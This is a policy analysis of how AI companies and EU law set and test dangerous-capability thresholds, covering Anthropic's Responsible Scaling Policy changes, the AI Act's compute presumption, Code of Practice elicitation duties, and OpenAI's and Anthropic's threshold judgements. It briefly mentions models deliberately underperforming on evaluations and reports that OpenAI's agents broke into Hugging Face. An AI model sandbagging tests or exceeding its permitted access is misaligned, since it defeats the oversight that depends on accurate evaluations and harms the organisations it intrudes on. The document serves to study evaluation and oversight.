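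In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the 1% budget and the buffer with more general duties to match the efforts expected of attackers and to estimate informally how further progress would affect the results. It kept the fourfold trigger but extended the time limit to six months of accumulated post-training enhancements, explaining that the shorter interval had led teams to test more often but less well. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as it stood in 2025, still allowed a model to keep the existing safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

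Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) dropped the fourfold trigger and the rule on accumulated enhancements. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

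The time limit is therefore about as strict as before on paper. But the old rule required new tests to account for improved post-training methods, while the current policy requires a new report and leaves the testing to Anthropic's judgement. If somebody publishes a much better harness for an existing Claude model, neither trigger between reports clearly applies, because Anthropic has not released a new model, so the harness's effect might not appear in a public analysis until the next Risk Report.

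The rewrite also weakened the consequences of finding that a model has reached a capability threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. The current policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations alone. Because a threshold judgement now triggers less automatically, a company has less reason to distort it, but an accurate judgement also guarantees less protection.

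### How EU law separates models from systems

GovAI lists the EU AI Act among the regulations that built on company policies. The Act, adopted in 2024, separates models from systems, a distinction the companies blur. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many different systems or applications. According to the recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, a model is an essential part of an AI system but needs further components, such as a user interface, to become one. Under this distinction, Astra is a model, and Astra inside Codex is a system.

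The strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning models with high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. It presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data before release, so most of a developer's post-training counts. Run-time computation and harnesses do not count towards the total.

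Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the legal threshold, and an enhancement has a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on one dangerous task:

3 × 10²⁴ × 5 = 1.5 × 10²⁵

On that task, the enhanced model performs like an unenhanced one trained with one and a half times the threshold compute, but the presumption does not apply to the enhanced model. Gains of this size were common in the 2023 review.

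Lawmakers could respond by lowering the threshold. To cover every model that a fivefold gain could lift past 10²⁵, they would have to set it at 2 × 10²⁴. A twentyfold gain would require a threshold of 5 × 10²³, which is not much more compute than it took to train GPT-3 in 2020. The strictest duties would then apply to many models that pose no unusual danger.

There is still a good case for using compute as a first filter. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, whereas a test score requires a finished model and a harness. A developer could also lower a test score, but not the compute figure, by putting little effort into elicitation. And the two models in the example are equal on only one task and probably very unequal on others. For a rule that only determines which developers must test thoroughly, a rough measure of general ability is more useful than a precise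 measure of one skill.

The filter is most likely to fail on a small model with a narrow but dangerous skill, or on one that becomes dangerous by using a lot of compute at run time. The Act allows for some of these cases by letting the European Commission designate a model below the compute threshold as presenting systemic risk, based on criteria that include benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A model above the threshold is presumed to present systemic risk, but its developer can use evidence about its capabilities to argue that it does not.

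### What the Code of Practice requires of testers

The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to do this. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in other ways that they comply with the Act.

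The Code is more demanding on elicitation than any of the three company frameworks. Signatories have to use at least state-of-the-art techniques that reduce the risk of under-elicitation and of deception by the model, including deliberate underperformance. The Code gives examples of suitable methods, such as adjusting the harness, tools and computing at run time, writing better prompts and fine-tuning. Testers then have to meet two minimum standards:

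1. **Attackers.** They match the elicitation abilities of the malicious users relevant to the risk.
2. **Expected use.** They match the conditions in which people are expected to use the model, for example with an equivalent harness and access to the same tools.

For the second standard, testers look at the systems that the developer has planned or considered, and at those in which people already use similar models, unless the developer can rule out such use of its own. A developer that offers its model through a coding agent could not comply by testing it only in a bare chat window. Testing Astra only in ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness would probably not comply either, because that harness discards reasoning that OpenAI's own products keep.

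Whether a developer has these legal duties therefore depends mainly on its model, which the developer then tests under the Code as part of realistic systems. This division is sensible because a developer can't test every system that customers will build but can test some that resemble them. One difficulty is that the "state of the art" keeps changing and experts may disagree about what it is. Another is that the best harness for a model may not exist until months after its release, when customers have had time to build one.

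The Code addresses the second difficulty with a safety margin and with updates. The margin must reflect uncertainty in the assessment, including possible under-elicitation, but the Code sets no figure. Signatories must update their report on a model if they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold. The Code's examples of changes that can undermine those conclusions include further post-training, new tools and more computing at run time. Signatories must also generally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Unlike Anthropic's current triggers, these rules can require a company to re-examine a model whose weights have not changed.

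METR (2025) published a template for a company framework that draws mainly on the Code's chapter on safety and security. METR says the template is neither the state of the art nor enough to reduce risks to acceptable levels. A company could thus meet most of the formal requirements with a document that METR itself considers inadequate.

### OpenAI's judgement on GPT-6 Astra

At the beginning of August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its model Astra met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. After more evidence and further evaluations, OpenAI named Astra the first model at that level in *Path to Astra* on 1 September.

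By 18 August, OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. It did so partly because of the preliminary evidence and partly because its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Under the framework, a system that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the higher Critical threshold also needs them during development. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have kept working on the model without those safeguards.

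OpenAI applies the designation to a model but explains it in terms of a system. It believes that Astra, given "the right tools and access", can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. This is a reasonable way to judge that a model is above a threshold, because OpenAI does not have to show that its harness was the best possible.

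Outsiders can check a positive finding of this kind by looking at what the model produced. OpenAI later gave a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, the same rating. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its developer, classified as high severity. Mozilla could confirm that the flaws were real without the weights, the harness or the token budget. It could not tell from the flaws alone how much of the work the researchers had done, so the flaws are better evidence that the model is dangerous than that it is autonomous. They are not direct evidence about Astra.

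### Anthropic's judgement on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had not reached CB-2. This negative finding concerns well-funded experts, so it depends heavily on the quality of the elicitation. Anthropic would need to have tested the model with people and tools comparable to those of the team in its definition, at every stage from designing a weapon to spreading it. Because nobody can safely run the whole project as a test, the testers have to study parts of it separately and judge whether the model could replace the missing specialist overall.

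The policy requires Anthropic's Risk Reports to present the evaluations and their results for each model they cover. But it doesn't require Anthropic to state the harness, the token budget, the amount of fine-tuning or how many hours experts spent with the model. Anthropic also revised the threshold's definition in May 2026 to fit the threat more closely, so findings from before and after that date are based on slightly different definitions.

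Independent researchers cannot easily repeat the test through the public service, because Anthropic runs classifiers that block dangerous chemical and biological requests and exempts only trusted users. If an outsider failed the tasks, the classifiers might be the cause, so the failure would be weak evidence about the model. Even a researcher with an exemption would have to keep the most important details secret.

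More disclosure does not automatically solve this. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon is 217 pages long, but thezvi complains in *Gemini 4 Argon* that it often gives scores without enough information to interpret them. In the report's summary, Google cannot rule out that the model has reached several thresholds, and OpenAI began from the same position with Astra.

An outside reviewer with access to private evidence can do much more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and extensive unpublished data from Anthropic. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but it doubted Anthropic's threshold judgement and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic could redact private information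 from the review, though METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

That review covered models older than Opus 5.5 and did not concern chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the report covering it is heavily redacted. A finding that a model is below CB-2 does not trigger a review, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request one.
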